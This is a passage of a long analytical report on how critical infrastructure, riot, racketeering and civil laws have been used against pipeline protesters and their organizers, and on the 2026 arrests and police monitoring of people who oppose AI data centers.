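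Prosecutors in Texas and West Virginia charged 39 people under the laws passed since 2017, and Louisiana police arrested 17 more. The table leaves out Georgia, where the charges against opponents of a police training center rest mainly on a domestic terrorism law. It also covers only protesters, and groups that track protest could miss a conviction under one of these laws for stealing copper wire from a substation.

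Even lists of protesters have gaps. The Guardian counted only four people in Louisiana, the number deputies arrested on the first day. A case against one or two people in a rural county, with no national group behind them, could easily go unnoticed. The true number of charges is therefore probably somewhat higher than 39, and there may be an unreported conviction.

In April 2023, French wrote of the critical infrastructure laws used to charge protesters that "nobody has ever been convicted under them". More than three years later, that still seems to be true of the laws passed since 2017 in Texas, Louisiana and West Virginia, unless Berkrot's case ended in an infrastructure conviction. Moore was convicted under an older Minnesota law, but that conviction no longer stands. It arguably wasn't an exception anyway, because French was describing the recent wave of laws.

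The statement is less reassuring than it sounds. Wagner went to jail in a case that began with an infrastructure charge. Prosecutors have failed to get convictions on such charges for various reasons. In some cases, a grand jury indicted on a lesser charge, a district attorney declined to prosecute or the defendant took a plea bargain. Only one court has thrown out a conviction because the law didn't fit the facts. In a state whose law covers construction, a prosecutor who has clear video of a trespass and won't bargain could well win.

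### Research on whether the laws deter protest

Some supporters have openly said they want deterrence. Frank Hoagland, who sponsored Ohio's bill, told fellow senators that it might make people "think twice" before destroying property or impeding infrastructure. Lars Dalseide, ALEC's spokesman, told the Guardian that the model bill "does not apply to climate activists", only to people who break into facilities or damage them. Hoagland's word "impede" is much broader, since people can impede infrastructure without breaking in or damaging anything.

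No published study appears to compare protest before and after a state passed one of these laws, or between states with and without one. Such a study would be hard to do because large pipeline protests are rare, so most states would contribute few events or none. Legislators also tend to pass the laws where they expect protests, and protest rises and falls with construction schedules and court orders. The coronavirus pandemic and the racial justice protests of 2020 fell in the middle of the period the study would cover.

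The closest comparison between states comes from ACLED, which collects data on protest and political violence. In 2021 it found that states where legislators had proposed strict anti-protest laws had, on average, the same rate of peaceful protests as other states. ACLED was testing whether violent protest explained the bills, and found that it mostly didn't. The comparison covers proposals of all kinds, many of which never passed, so it cannot show whether a law changed behavior. Suh and Tarrow's *Suppression by Stealth* also examines why legislatures write such bills, not their effects.

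Worldwide figures are no better as a test of whether crackdowns deter protest. ICT's *Here's the global playbook being used to crack down on climate protest* describes a study that found climate and environmental protests had risen every year since 2018 while governments punished them more heavily. Protest could rise worldwide and still fall at pipeline sites in Oklahoma, and the worldwide increase might have been faster without the crackdown.

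The best evidence on how punishment affects activists comes from Britain, where the laws are different. *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,375 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion UK's mailing list. People who had experienced repression, such as arrest or surveillance, were more willing to break rules in future protests, even after accounting for their past activism. This was partly because they were less afraid, and less fearful people were more willing to break rules. Expecting repression had no direct link to people's plans.

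Extinction Rebellion UK's own summary also reports that, among people who had never been arrested, those who feared the criminal justice system were less willing to act. Just over 10 percent of respondents had been arrested, and 1 percent had been to jail.

The survey is limited because it measured only stated intentions, and someone who had given up on protest after an arrest would probably have left the mailing list. Arrest in Britain also rarely exposes a peaceful protester to a felony record or a ten-year sentence. Sprengholz and Meier, in a paper on the German climate group Last Generation, note that earlier research on other movements found that repression deterred protest in some cases and encouraged it in others. Most likely, harsh penalties deter people who are only thinking of joining and have much less effect on those who have already been arrested.

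The main American evidence on whether these laws deter protest comes from interviews. Sisney told the Guardian that he now approaches protest with "a great deal of caution", and Karen Savage, the journalist arrested in Louisiana, avoided covering later protests. Accounts like these can show how a law affects people, for instance through bail conditions or a lost job offer, which a survey might never ask about. They can't show how common deterrence is, because reporters mostly interview people who protested and got into trouble, and rarely meet those who read about the penalties and stayed home.

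Interviews can also understate deterrence. The Sierra Club's *States Are Criminalizing Environmental Protest* presents Gina Cunningham, a Miami artist who went to Standing Rock in 2016, as undeterred by the new state laws. But her next planned protest was against a pipeline in Canada, where those laws don't apply.

*Making oil critical* (Laurent 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, uses 51 interviews with legislators, activists and lobbyists and a case study of the Bayou Bridge arrests to explain how the bills spread and why they passed in some states and not others. It wasn't designed to measure how many people stopped protesting.

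### Restraint, deterrence or irrelevance

Some prosecutors probably reserve the heavy charges for sabotage and charge sit-ins as ordinary trespass, which could explain the low number of prosecutions. But Harris County charged all 31 people connected with a banner protest, and West Virginia used its law against people in rocking chairs. Charging records would show whether restraint explains the low number. If Oklahoma prosecutors, for example, had handled fifty trespass arrests at listed facilities since 2017 and charged nearly all of them as ordinary trespass, that would be evidence of restraint.

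The laws might also have worked so well that few people dared to break them. In that case, blockades should have become rarer at listed sites after a law passed, but not at similar sites across the state line. The Mountain Valley Pipeline would be a good test because the same company was building it on both sides of a state line in the same months. Published reports give only a combined number of arrests, so a researcher would have to get records from each county and allow for where the crews were working. The known cases count against a strong effect on committed activists. Greenpeace went ahead with its bridge protest eleven days after the Texas law took effect, and the Greenbrier six held their sit-in three years after West Virginia passed its law.

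In most states, the simplest explanation for the low number of prosecutions is that nobody has been obstructing pipelines. Hoagland admitted that Ohio had seen nothing like the protests elsewhere, though he thought "it makes sense to be prepared". A list of contested projects in each state since its law took effect would show how many chances prosecutors had. In Louisiana and Texas, police or prosecutors used the new law within three weeks of its taking effect, as soon as there was a disruptive protest. That suggests prosecutions have stayed low mainly because there have been few such protests. Data centers could lead to more of them. Texas, where the law already covers substations and their building sites, had more data center protests on July 18, 2026, than any other state.

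## Lawsuits and charges against organizers in the Dakotas and Georgia

The people charged over pipelines in Texas and West Virginia had taken part in the protests themselves. Long campaigns also need people who may never go near the site but who raise money, train volunteers, post bail and write press releases. Governments and companies have gone after these people too. South Dakota used a riot law, a pipeline company in North Dakota used ordinary civil claims, and Georgia used terrorism and racketeering laws. Of these, only the Georgia terrorism law mentions critical infrastructure.

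Two Supreme Court decisions limit all such efforts. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for urging others to break the law only if the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had sued the organizers of a boycott by Black residents. The Court held that the organizers did not have to pay for business lost through a peaceful boycott, or for other people's violence unless they had authorized, directed or ratified it.

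### South Dakota's "riot boosting" act

In 2019 South Dakota expected protests against Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried Canadian oil across the state. Legislators introduced and passed Senate Bill 189 in the last week of their session, and it took effect on March 27. The law let the state, a county or a city sue anyone who "directs, advises, encourages, or solicits" people in a riot to commit acts of force or violence. The person did not have to be at the riot, and nobody had to be convicted of a crime first.

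Anyone who "solicits or compensates" another person to break a law or to be arrested could owe triple damages. The state could move the money into a separate fund that paid for policing and jailing pipeline opponents. The *Riot Boosting/PEACE Fund Legislative Briefing Packet* (2019) contains the text of the act and the state's answer to the lawsuit that followed. In that answer, the state admitted that billionaire donor George Soros was named at Governor Kristi Noem's press conference on the act as an example of someone who funds protests.

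Four organizations, including the Sierra Club and the Indigenous Environmental Network, and two Native American activists sued on March 28. They also challenged two older felonies that punished encouraging a riot in almost the same words. The penalties ran to as much as 25 years in prison, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Blocks South Dakota Laws Suppressing Pipeline Protests*. (The ACLU, the American Civil Liberties Union, represented the plaintiffs.)

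In September 2019, in *Dakota Rural Action v. Noem*, Judge Lawrence Piersol granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue when the challengers are likely to win. He blocked enforcement of both felonies, two of the act's three definitions of riot boosting, and the line on triple damages.

Piersol objected mainly to the words "advise", "encourage" and "solicit", which he found much vaguer than "direct". Techdirt's *Federal Court Blocks South Dakota's Pro-Pipeline, Anti-First Amendment 'Riot Boosting' Law* (2019) quotes his examples of protected ways to encourage protesters, such as writing a letter to the editor, giving them ten dollars or bringing them coffee. He also cited a speech in which Charles Evers, a local NAACP leader, warned that people who broke the Mississippi boycott would have their necks broken. The Supreme Court had protected even that speech because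 it did not set off immediate violence.

The coffee example slightly overstates the reach of the act, which applied only to people who encouraged rioters to commit "acts of force or violence". The state argued that nobody could reasonably fear prosecution for protected speech. But the triple damages sentence covered asking someone to commit any unlawful act, however peaceful. Piersol applied it to Birmingham, Alabama, where Martin Luther King Jr. defended breaking unjust laws in his letter from jail, and reasoned that King and his organization could have owed triple damages under a law like South Dakota's. He blocked the sentence because it failed the *Brandenburg* test and infringed on protected speech and association, though he did not think it was vague.

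The state had asked for a more lenient standard of review, relying on a Virginia court's ruling in a prosecution under the federal riot act. In 2020 the appeals court in that case struck down the parts of the act that punished encouraging or promoting a riot, which supports Piersol's reasoning.

### Why this challenge succeeded and Louisiana's failed

Louisiana's law applies to people who stay on private land after an order to leave, and the Fifth Circuit could narrow it to something close to ordinary trespass. South Dakota's law applied to speech and spending, and a judge could not easily have narrowed the word "encourages" without rewriting the act. The state asked Piersol to refer the case to the South Dakota Supreme Court, which could have tried to narrow the law, but he refused.

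Groups could also sue more easily in South Dakota. In *White Hat v. Murrill*, the Fifth Circuit ended the advocacy groups' case by holding that Louisiana's attorney general did not enforce the trespass law. Piersol was bound by Eighth Circuit precedent, under which the general power of a governor and attorney general to enforce state law was enough to allow a suit against them. Noem and her attorney general did not contest the point. The Sierra Club could therefore challenge the act before anyone had protested, although Piersol dismissed a county sheriff from the case.

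The victory has limits as a precedent because a single trial judge issued the order at an early stage and the state settled before any appeals court reviewed it. The settlement came on October 24, 2019, five weeks after the order. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Dakota Rural Action v. Noem*, the state agreed not to enforce the provisions Piersol had blocked. Piersol dismissed the case five days later but kept the power to enforce the settlement.

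In March 2020 Noem signed a replacement, the South Dakota Legislature's *House Bill 1117* (2020), which repealed the felony of encouraging a riot and made it a felony to incite one. It also narrowed the definition of riot, which had included threats, to three or more people intentionally using force to injure someone or damage property. The draft that the state circulated in December 2019 defined incitement as urging at least three people to use imminent force, with the intent to cause a riot, when the urging was likely to produce that force. This is very close to the *Brandenburg* test. Associated Press' *South Dakota governor revives 'riot-boosting' criminal, civil penalties* (2020) presented the new law as a revival of the old one, and the state can still sue for damages, including punitive damages. But according to BillTrack50's summary, the law makes an exception for advocating ideas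 without urging imminent violence.

The law applies at a data center as much as at a pipeline. Under the law, an organizer who asks neighbors to sit down in front of a gate is not inciting a riot, because sitting down is not force, but someone who tells an angry crowd at the fence to smash a transformer might be.

### Energy Transfer's case against Greenpeace

Energy Transfer, the Texas company behind the Dakota Access Pipeline, used older law against Greenpeace over the 2016 and 2017 protests at Standing Rock. It first sued in federal court in August 2017, under the racketeering statute, and lost. In 2019 it sued Greenpeace USA, Greenpeace International and Greenpeace Fund in a North Dakota state court.

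The trial took place in Morton County, where the protests had disrupted many residents' lives. On March 19, 2025, the jury found all three organizations liable and awarded about $667 million. Judge James Gion cut the award to $345,358,436 in October 2025 and entered final judgment the following February. The Climate Litigation Database's *Energy Transfer LP v. Greenpeace International* describes how he ruled on each claim.

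| Claim | What it means | Gion's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to land | Entering land without permission | Upheld for the pipeline's owner only, because the developers had no interest in the land |
| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with movable property, such as machinery | Upheld, with limits on the developers' punitive damages |
| Conversion | Taking property, or disabling it for long enough to amount to taking it | Thrown out, because nothing showed that equipment was out of use for a significant time |
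| Nuisance | Unreasonably interfering with the use of property | Upheld, with limits on the developers' punitive damages |
| Defamation | Publishing false statements that harm a reputation | Upheld, without punitive damages or a duplicate claim |
| Interference with business | Wrongly damaging a company's dealings with others | Upheld |
| Conspiracy | Agreeing with others to do any of this | Upheld, with lower damages |

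The jury also found Greenpeace liable for aiding and abetting trespass and nuisance by others. Under that claim, an organization can owe damages for harm other people caused, such as damage to a bulldozer.

The two sides disagree about what the jury punished. Energy Transfer argued at trial that Greenpeace had paid outsiders to come to North Dakota, trained protesters, sent equipment for blockades, and spread false claims, including that the company had deliberately destroyed sacred sites. When Gion refused a new trial on November 2, 2026, the company said the order confirmed that Greenpeace was "responsible for the harm it caused", according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026).

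Greenpeace's lawyers told the jury that its staff had played little part in the protests, which the Standing Rock Sioux led. In its statement the same day, Greenpeace (2026) accused Energy Transfer of trying to erase that Indigenous leadership from history. Greenpeace calls the case a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP), a suit brought to silence critics by making them spend money on lawyers. The company denies this.

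Both accounts describe part of the judgment. The defamation award is for speech, although the First Amendment does not protect every false statement about a company. The awards over machinery and land are for physical acts, most of them by people who were not defendants. To hold Greenpeace liable for other people's unlawful acts, *Claiborne Hardware* requires evidence that it authorized, directed or ratified those particular acts. General support for the protests is not enough. Piersol relied on the same decision to block a statute based on its text. In North Dakota there was no special statute to strike down, so the dispute is about what Greenpeace did and whether the judge instructed the jury correctly.

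Greenpeace also says that the evidence was inaccurate or irrelevant, that the verdict form contained major errors, and that the jury pool was biased, partly because the local economy depends on energy. Mailers attacking the protests had gone out in the area before the trial. Gion answered that every juror had sworn to be impartial, and that a second trial in Fargo could delay other cases there for years. He left the alleged legal errors to the appeal.

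A group calling itself the Independent Trial Monitoring Committee watched all 18 days of the trial and published a 40-page report in September 2026. The committee called the trial unfair and the damages "wildly exorbitant", according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace’s rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (2026). Its members are not obviously neutral. One member, Steven Donziger, won a $9.5 billion judgment against Chevron that an American judge later found he had obtained by fraud. The committee's complaint about the jury pool still seems reasonable, since courts often move trials for weaker reasons.

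Greenpeace says it will appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court, which has already ruled against it on two side issues. In March 2025 the court refused to move the trial. In May 2026, with the chief justice dissenting, it ordered Gion to restrict a lawsuit Greenpeace International had brought against Energy Transfer in the Netherlands under a European Union directive against SLAPPs. Drugmand (2026) reported in *Greenpeace’s Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* that the Dutch case was moving forward in June. Gion's order in August bars Greenpeace International from arguing in that case that the North Dakota suit had no legal foundation or seeking money to offset the verdict. Greenpeace can still pursue its complaints about the earlier racketeering suit and about alleged out-of-court defamation.

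The judgment carries 11 percent annual interest from the date of the verdict, or about $38 million a year. A losing defendant may have to post a bond to stop the winner from collecting during an appeal. In February 2025, after jury selection, Greenpeace warned that it could not survive such a bond.

None of this depended on a critical infrastructure law. North Dakota passed its law against interfering with critical infrastructure in 2019, after the protests had ended, and the claims in the table are available in some form in every state. The sums are far larger than the fines that laws based on ALEC's model bill impose on organizations, which reach $1 million in Oklahoma. For an advocacy group, a civil suit by the developer is a more serious bankruptcy risk than a fine under a trespass law.

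### Terrorism charges over the Atlanta training center

Atlanta's police and fire training center is in a forest in DeKalb County, just outside the city limits. Opponents, who call it Cop City, objected to clearing the trees and to what they saw as the militarization of the police. Some camped in the forest to stop construction.

Georgia's domestic terrorism law dates from 2017. Legislators said it was a response to mass killings and cited the murder of nine Black churchgoers in South Carolina. The infrastructure clause covers anyone who commits or attempts a felony intending to disable or destroy "critical infrastructure, a state or government facility, or a public transportation system", with major economic loss as the result. The person must also intend to intimidate civilians or coerce the government. The sentence is five to 35 years. The law's open-ended definition of critical infrastructure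 includes physical or virtual systems that serve the public, with communication among the examples.

Between December 2022 and early March 2023, police arrested more than 40 people in connection with the protests and charged them under this law. French reported that the warrants accused most of them of no specific crime beyond trespassing. Police accused them of "participating" with others who had allegedly committed arson or fired guns. As evidence, officers cited black clothing, muddy shoes, and the phone number of a legal support group written on an arm. Judges denied bail to many of them, and on March 23 they again refused it to nine of the 22 people still in the DeKalb County jail.

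The violence the state cited did occur. In January 2023, state troopers clearing the forest shot and killed a protester, Manuel Paez Terán, and a trooper was wounded. The state says Paez Terán fired first, which the family disputes. Days later, masked protesters burned a police car in downtown Atlanta. On March 5, a large group threw rocks and firebombs at officers at the site and set construction equipment on fire. Police arrested many people that day at a music festival elsewhere in the forest and charged 23 with domestic terrorism.

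Burning a bulldozer can be a felony, and a prosecutor could reasonably argue that the arsonists meant to coerce the city. Ordinary trespass is a misdemeanor in Georgia and cannot support a terrorism charge by itself, so the state had to connect each trespasser to somebody else's felony. Lauren Regan, a lawyer coordinating the defense, told French that trespassers were very unlikely to be convicted of terrorism, but that her clients were already suffering the worst consequences in jail.

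The same difficulty would protect most people who oppose a data center in Georgia. A data center that serves the public would fit the state's definition of critical infrastructure more easily than the lists in Texas or Louisiana. But a sit-in at its gate would rarely involve a felony, and the protesters would not be trying to destroy anything. They would face legal risk if someone else at the same protest committed arson.

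### The racketeering indictment

In August 2023 a grand jury indicted 61 people under Georgia's racketeering law, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Legislatures wrote such laws to prosecute organized crime. Prosecutors must prove a pattern of crimes in service of a common enterprise, but can then hold everyone in the enterprise responsible for the pattern.

Chris Carr, Georgia's attorney general, argued that the movement was a criminal enterprise. The indictment dated the conspiracy from May 25, 2020, the day a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and well before Atlanta's council approved the training center. The acts it listed included throwing firebombs, reimbursing people for supplies and handing out flyers. Three defendants ran the Atlanta Solidarity Fund, which paid bail for arrested protesters. Police had raided their house in May 2023 and arrested them on charges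 of money laundering and charity fraud. Prosecutors dropped the money laundering counts in September 2024.

In September 2025, Judge Kevin Farmer said that Carr had needed the governor's permission to bring the racketeering case and had never obtained it. By the end of the year, Farmer had dismissed the racketeering charges against all 61 defendants for that reason, and Carr's office said it would appeal. Farmer had indicated that domestic terrorism charges against five of the defendants, over the burned police car, could go ahead.

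The ruling concerned only who may prosecute, so no court decided whether organizing a protest campaign, or reimbursing its expenses, can count as racketeering. Another attorney general could try the same theory with written authorization from the governor. By the time of the ruling, the defendants had spent more than two years under indictment.

### The referendum petition

Other opponents of the training center tried to put it to a vote. Atlanta lets residents petition for a referendum to repeal an ordinance. In 2023 campaigners began collecting the roughly 58,000 signatures needed for a vote on the ordinance that leased the site to the Atlanta Police Foundation, the nonprofit building the center.

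City rules allowed only Atlanta residents to collect signatures, which excluded the site's closest neighbors because the site is outside the city. Some of them sued, and in July 2023 a federal judge suspended the rule and gave the campaign more time. The city appealed and also argued that the whole petition was invalid because voters could not undo a lease the city had already signed. On September 1 the federal appeals court put the judge's order on hold.

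Ten days later the campaign delivered boxes that it said held more than 116,000 signatures. The city clerk refused to begin checking them while the appeal was pending, because the original deadline had passed. Not all the signatures would have been valid, but the campaign had roughly twice as many as it needed. The center opened in spring 2025 without a vote.

The city stopped the petition without needing any designation, through a residency rule, a deadline, an argument about contracts and the resulting delay. Data center opponents have done better in public votes so far. But a city that has already signed a lease or a development agreement could use Atlanta's contract argument against the next petition. Campaigners are safer if they file before the contract is signed and check who is allowed to collect signatures.

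### Federal bills on funders and sponsors

Several bills in Congress would extend liability to the groups behind a protest. ICNL listed the following as pending in August 2026:

- The SPONSOR Act, introduced in February 2026, concerns charities that act as fiscal sponsors, which lend their tax status and accounting to smaller groups. It would make them liable for certain conduct related to the sponsorship, including physically blocking goods in order to stop their lawful movement.
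- The Stop FUNDERS Act, from July 2025, would add riot offenses to the crimes that can support a federal racketeering case, with up to 20 years in prison.
- H.R. 4232, from June 2025, would end a nonprofit's tax exemption and federal funding if an officer or board member is convicted of a riot offense or of impeding a federal officer.
- H.R. 4015 and its Senate companion, also from June 2025, would make it a federal crime to obstruct commerce by blocking a public road, or to conspire to do so, with up to five years in prison.

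The SPONSOR Act could matter most to opponents of data centers. Many of their groups are only months old, and a new group without its own tax status may well work through a charity that sponsors it and handles its donations. If the group's members stopped trucks on the way to a building site, the developer could sue that charity. The bill's sponsors say it is aimed at people who fund violent protests, but people can block a truck without violence. Some established charities would probably stop sponsoring protest groups to avoid being sued.

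The Stop FUNDERS Act would also let private companies bring racketeering suits over riots and seek triple damages. Energy Transfer's federal racketeering suit over Standing Rock failed, but a similar suit might do better if the bill became law. The federal definition of a riot is broad enough that it can apply when one person in a group commits violence. Courts would probably require proof of an agreement to riot, but a small organization could run out of money before a court decided that question.

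By ICNL's reading, H.R. 4232 would extend even further beyond the protest, to a board member who acted independently of the nonprofit. All of these bills, like the pipeline bill S. 1017, will expire with this Congress in January, though members often reintroduce bills that fail.

### Suits by data center developers

Data center developers' best-known lawsuits have been against local governments, not residents. In September 2025, for example, Related Digital sued Saline Township, Michigan, after the township board refused to rezone farmland for a very large campus. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. Such a suit can defeat a project's opponents without naming them as defendants, because a small township may not be able to afford to defend its decision in court.

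A developer that wanted to sue protesters could follow the example of Energy Transfer or the company behind the Mountain Valley Pipeline, and no court would need to decide whether a data center is critical infrastructure. Trespass and nuisance claims would work for a blocked gate or a damaged excavator. The developer could also claim interference with business if opponents persuaded a bank or tenant to pull out, though persuading them with truthful arguments is lawful.

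Opponents' protection from lawsuits would depend heavily on the state. Most states, though not North Dakota, have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant ask a court to dismiss a suit over public speech early, and often to make the plaintiff pay the legal fees. These laws help people who are sued for what they said at a zoning hearing or wrote online, but do little for those who physically block construction, for example by locking themselves to a crane.

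A company that sues for defamation over statements about pollution or water also risks having to hand over its records, because the defendant can demand them to show that the statements were true. Greenpeace asked for Energy Transfer's pipeline safety documents, and the trial court allowed it. Energy Transfer asked the state Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the documents were irrelevant because it had dropped its defamation claims over water and climate, but the court declined. A developer that sued a neighbor for saying its campus would drain the local wells might have to hand over its own water projections.

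## Arrests and police monitoring at data center protests in 2026

American police have so far arrested data center opponents mostly at public meetings, for minor offenses that were illegal long before the laws passed after Standing Rock. No American data center site seems to have had a blockade like those on the Bayou Bridge and Mountain Valley pipelines. Police monitoring has been more widespread than arrests and began before most of the protests.

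### The count of 37 arrests

The only national count of arrests at data center protests appears to be *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), published on August 3 by the technology news site Futurism. Wilkins counted at least 37 arrests since the start of the year and 12 cases in which police stepped in to keep protesters or speakers from confronting officials. He thinks the true number of these interventions is much higher, because they are less likely to make the news.

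That remark suggests that Futurism built its count from news reports, in which case the count would also miss arrests in places with little local press. The 12 interventions include one in which police stepped in after a Utah senator slapped a phone out of a reporter's hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (2026). The same summary says that most of the 37 people had acted peacefully and that most had broken "petty rules".

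The total for the whole year is almost certainly higher than 37, since the protests have continued, but nobody appears to have published a later count. In October a deputy in Utah slammed a woman to the ground while she was protesting the approval of a data center, and she has demanded that the deputy be fired (Common Dreams' *‘This Is Assault’* (2026)).

The best-documented arrests all began at public meetings.

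| Person | Meeting | Alleged offense | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darren Blanchard | City council, Claremore, Oklahoma, February | Criminal trespass | He is contesting it; no verdict public |
| Ismael Arvizu | County board, Imperial County, California, April | Trespassing, disturbing the peace, resisting arrest, threatening an official | Sent to the district attorney; no decision public |
| Pablo Payan | Public meeting, Hobart, Indiana, May | Criminal trespass, disorderly conduct | None public |
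| Lux Claridge | City meeting, Emporia, Kansas, July | Interfering with police | Dropped in August |

Police also arrested three women in Wisconsin who refused to leave a meeting and chanted "recall" at council members who had supported a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. Including them, these cases make up at most seven of the 37 arrests Futurism counted. The rest may include arrests on a street or at a construction gate.

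### Claremore, Hobart and Emporia

Claremore's city council met on February 17 to hear residents' concerns about a planned data center called Project Mustang. City officials had signed nondisclosure agreements about the project, and many residents felt that the city had approved it without asking them. Police arrested Blanchard, a farmer, after he exceeded his three-minute speaking limit by about 30 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oklahoma City tries to charge farmer arrested at data center debate $17,000*.

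Blanchard's trespass charge carries a $200 penalty (404 Media's *Bodycam Shows Moment Cops Arrested a Man for Speaking Too Long*). He was told that the body camera footage of his arrest would cost him $17,000, the figure in the Tom's Hardware headline. He has shared the footage with 404 Media and says he will fight the charge.

In Hobart, officials were discussing a very large Amazon data center when Payan, a maintenance manager, refused to identify himself for the record before speaking. Officers began to escort him out, and he says they arrested him when he asked why. He later called the arrest "a flex of power" in comments to a Chicago television station.

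Emporia is the only one of the three cities where the charge has a known outcome. Officers dragged Claridge, a teacher, out of a meeting about data centers after Claridge clapped (Gault 2026, *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting*). Accounts differ on whether the clapping came during a presentation or after an opponent had finished speaking. The difference matters because applause between speakers disrupts very little. The gigawatt-scale project won approval anyway (Morales 2026, *Teacher arrested for clapping in support of opposition*). In late August the city dropped the charge "without prejudice", which means that it could file the charge again (Tom's Hardware, *Kansas town drops charges against teacher who clapped during public hearings*).

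Arvizu's arrest in Imperial County also followed applause. King reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Man speaking against data center arrested at Imperial County board meeting* that another resident had held up recall signatures and told the board's chair, Peggy Price, "Count your days." Arvizu cheered. He says an officer then made him leave without explaining why, and that he learned at the jail that he was accused of threatening Price, which he denies. Supporters raised his $5,000 bond. "Count your days" could be a threat or a remark about a recall election, but Arvizu didn't say it. The board voted 4–1 to approve the step the developer needed.

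The allegations in these four cases mostly concern what the person did once officials wanted them to leave, not what they said about data centers. Residents have a right to attend public meetings, but staying after a valid order to leave can be trespass, and arguing with the officer can be interference or disorderly conduct. Courts generally let a council limit speaking time and remove people who disrupt a meeting, as long as it treats supporters and opponents alike. A defendant's most useful evidence may therefore be video of a data center supporter who was allowed to stay after applauding or exceeding the time limit.

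The same evidence matters if the person later sues the police for retaliation. Under *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), such a suit usually fails if the officer had legal grounds for the arrest. The Supreme Court made an exception for people who can show that police normally don't arrest others for the same conduct, and in *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) it made the exception easier to use.

Another Kansas city, Edgerton, sued opponents instead of calling the police. Its suit targeted two residents, Kimberly Twente and Carrie Schmidt, and their nonprofit over a petition for a public vote on a proposed data center. On September 3, Judge Stephanie Goodenow struck the suit under the state's anti-SLAPP law, the Kansas Public Speech Protection Act, which let the residents end the case early, and the petition can go ahead (Gaug (2026), in *Judge dismisses City of Edgerton’s lawsuit against two residents*).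 In Atlanta, by contrast, the city's appeal and its refusal to check signatures delayed the training center petition until the vote no longer mattered.

### No known charge under an infrastructure law

Police in Claremore, Hobart and Emporia did not use the critical infrastructure trespass laws in Oklahoma, Indiana and Kansas, probably because those laws cover sites such as refineries and substations, not council chambers. In Oklahoma, a person who walks past the warning signs at a substation risks a fine of at least $1,000 and six months in jail. Blanchard faces a $200 fine because his alleged trespass was at a public meeting.

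No one arrested at a data center protest in 2026 is known to have been charged under a critical infrastructure law. Confidence in this finding is only moderate because it rests on a handful of cases, and nobody appears to have checked the court records of the others.

Still, the result is unsurprising given where the arrests took place. The pipeline protesters charged in Texas and West Virginia had stopped ships or blocked machines. Data center opponents have mostly been trying to change a vote, and the laws protect only facilities. Louisiana could be an exception because its list now includes "government facilities," so a prosecutor could at least try to turn a case like Blanchard's into a felony.

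### The Philadelphia bulletin

On June 1, 2026, The Intercept published a confidential police bulletin about opposition to AI data centers. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, traced it to the Philadelphia Police Department's Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center that shares intelligence among local, state and federal agencies. Its analysts wrote that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in physical or cyber attacks on data centers in the region, and sent the bulletin to other agencies through the national fusion center network.

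According to the Miami Herald's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media* (2026), a Philadelphia Inquirer story, the bulletin appears to date from December 4, 2025, and about three of its 13 pages concern data centers. The analysts had thin evidence, relying on news articles, a journal article and open-source reports from the Department of Homeland Security. They expressed "medium confidence" in the threat but acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to attack any facility near Philadelphia.

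The analysts collected some alarming posts, in which people wrote about burning data centers down or visiting them with explosives. They also included material that was not alarming, such as a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*.

Peaceful opponents have more reason to worry about the bulletin's list of warning signs. The analysts told police that signs of a growing threat might include "more disruptive First Amendment activity", small acts of vandalism, online calls to boycott or protest, and "extensive criticism" of higher utility bills. People complain about utility bills almost everywhere that a company proposes a large data center, so those complaints don't help police identify who might be dangerous. An officer who took the list seriously could end up monitoring many residents who pose no threat.

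Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, would not discuss the bulletin or say whether the monitoring continues. He told the Inquirer that officers at the center routinely analyze public information to identify threats to many kinds of targets, and that their assessments were not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". His answer is less convincing because the analysts' list included boycotts and utility bills. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the bulletin an effort to "demonize community opposition".

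The law does little to stop this kind of monitoring. Police can read public posts without a warrant. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing lawful speech, but someone who only suspects that police are watching will struggle to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about Army surveillance of civilian protest, the Supreme Court held that people could not sue merely because the existence of the program made them afraid to speak.

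A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, sets stricter rules for files on individuals in intelligence databases that several agencies share and that receive certain federal grants. Agencies may keep information about a person only if they reasonably suspect that person of criminal conduct, and they may not collect information about someone's political views unless it relates directly to a crime. But a bulletin that quotes unnamed users probably doesn't count as a file on an individual, so analysts can describe a whole movement as a possible threat without breaking the rule.

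Data centers attracted this attention without having a federal sector of their own because the analysts already treated them as infrastructure. WIRED obtained a larger set of reports on "anti-tech extremists" written by the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, according to Gizmodo. Fusion centers had earlier warned police about opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 pipelines. Pennsylvania had a similar case in 2010, when its governor apologized because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. The designation that AI lobbyists want could lead companies and federal agents to share more information, which would add to existing monitoring.

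### Threats and violence

Police can cite real incidents. For each one, the table shows what has happened and, separately, how closely it concerns data centers.

| Incident | Stage of the case | Connection to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 shots fired into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, April | FBI investigating; no arrest in the first days | A note read "No Data Centers"; he had voted for one |
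| Firebomb thrown at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, April | Prosecutors accuse one man | Indirect: investigators say he had written against AI |
| Death threats to officials in Saline Township, Michigan, by May | The treasurer resigned; no charges known | Direct |
| Alleged plot against a UFC fight night at the White House, June | Five people charged with conspiracy to commit murder | One of several grievances |
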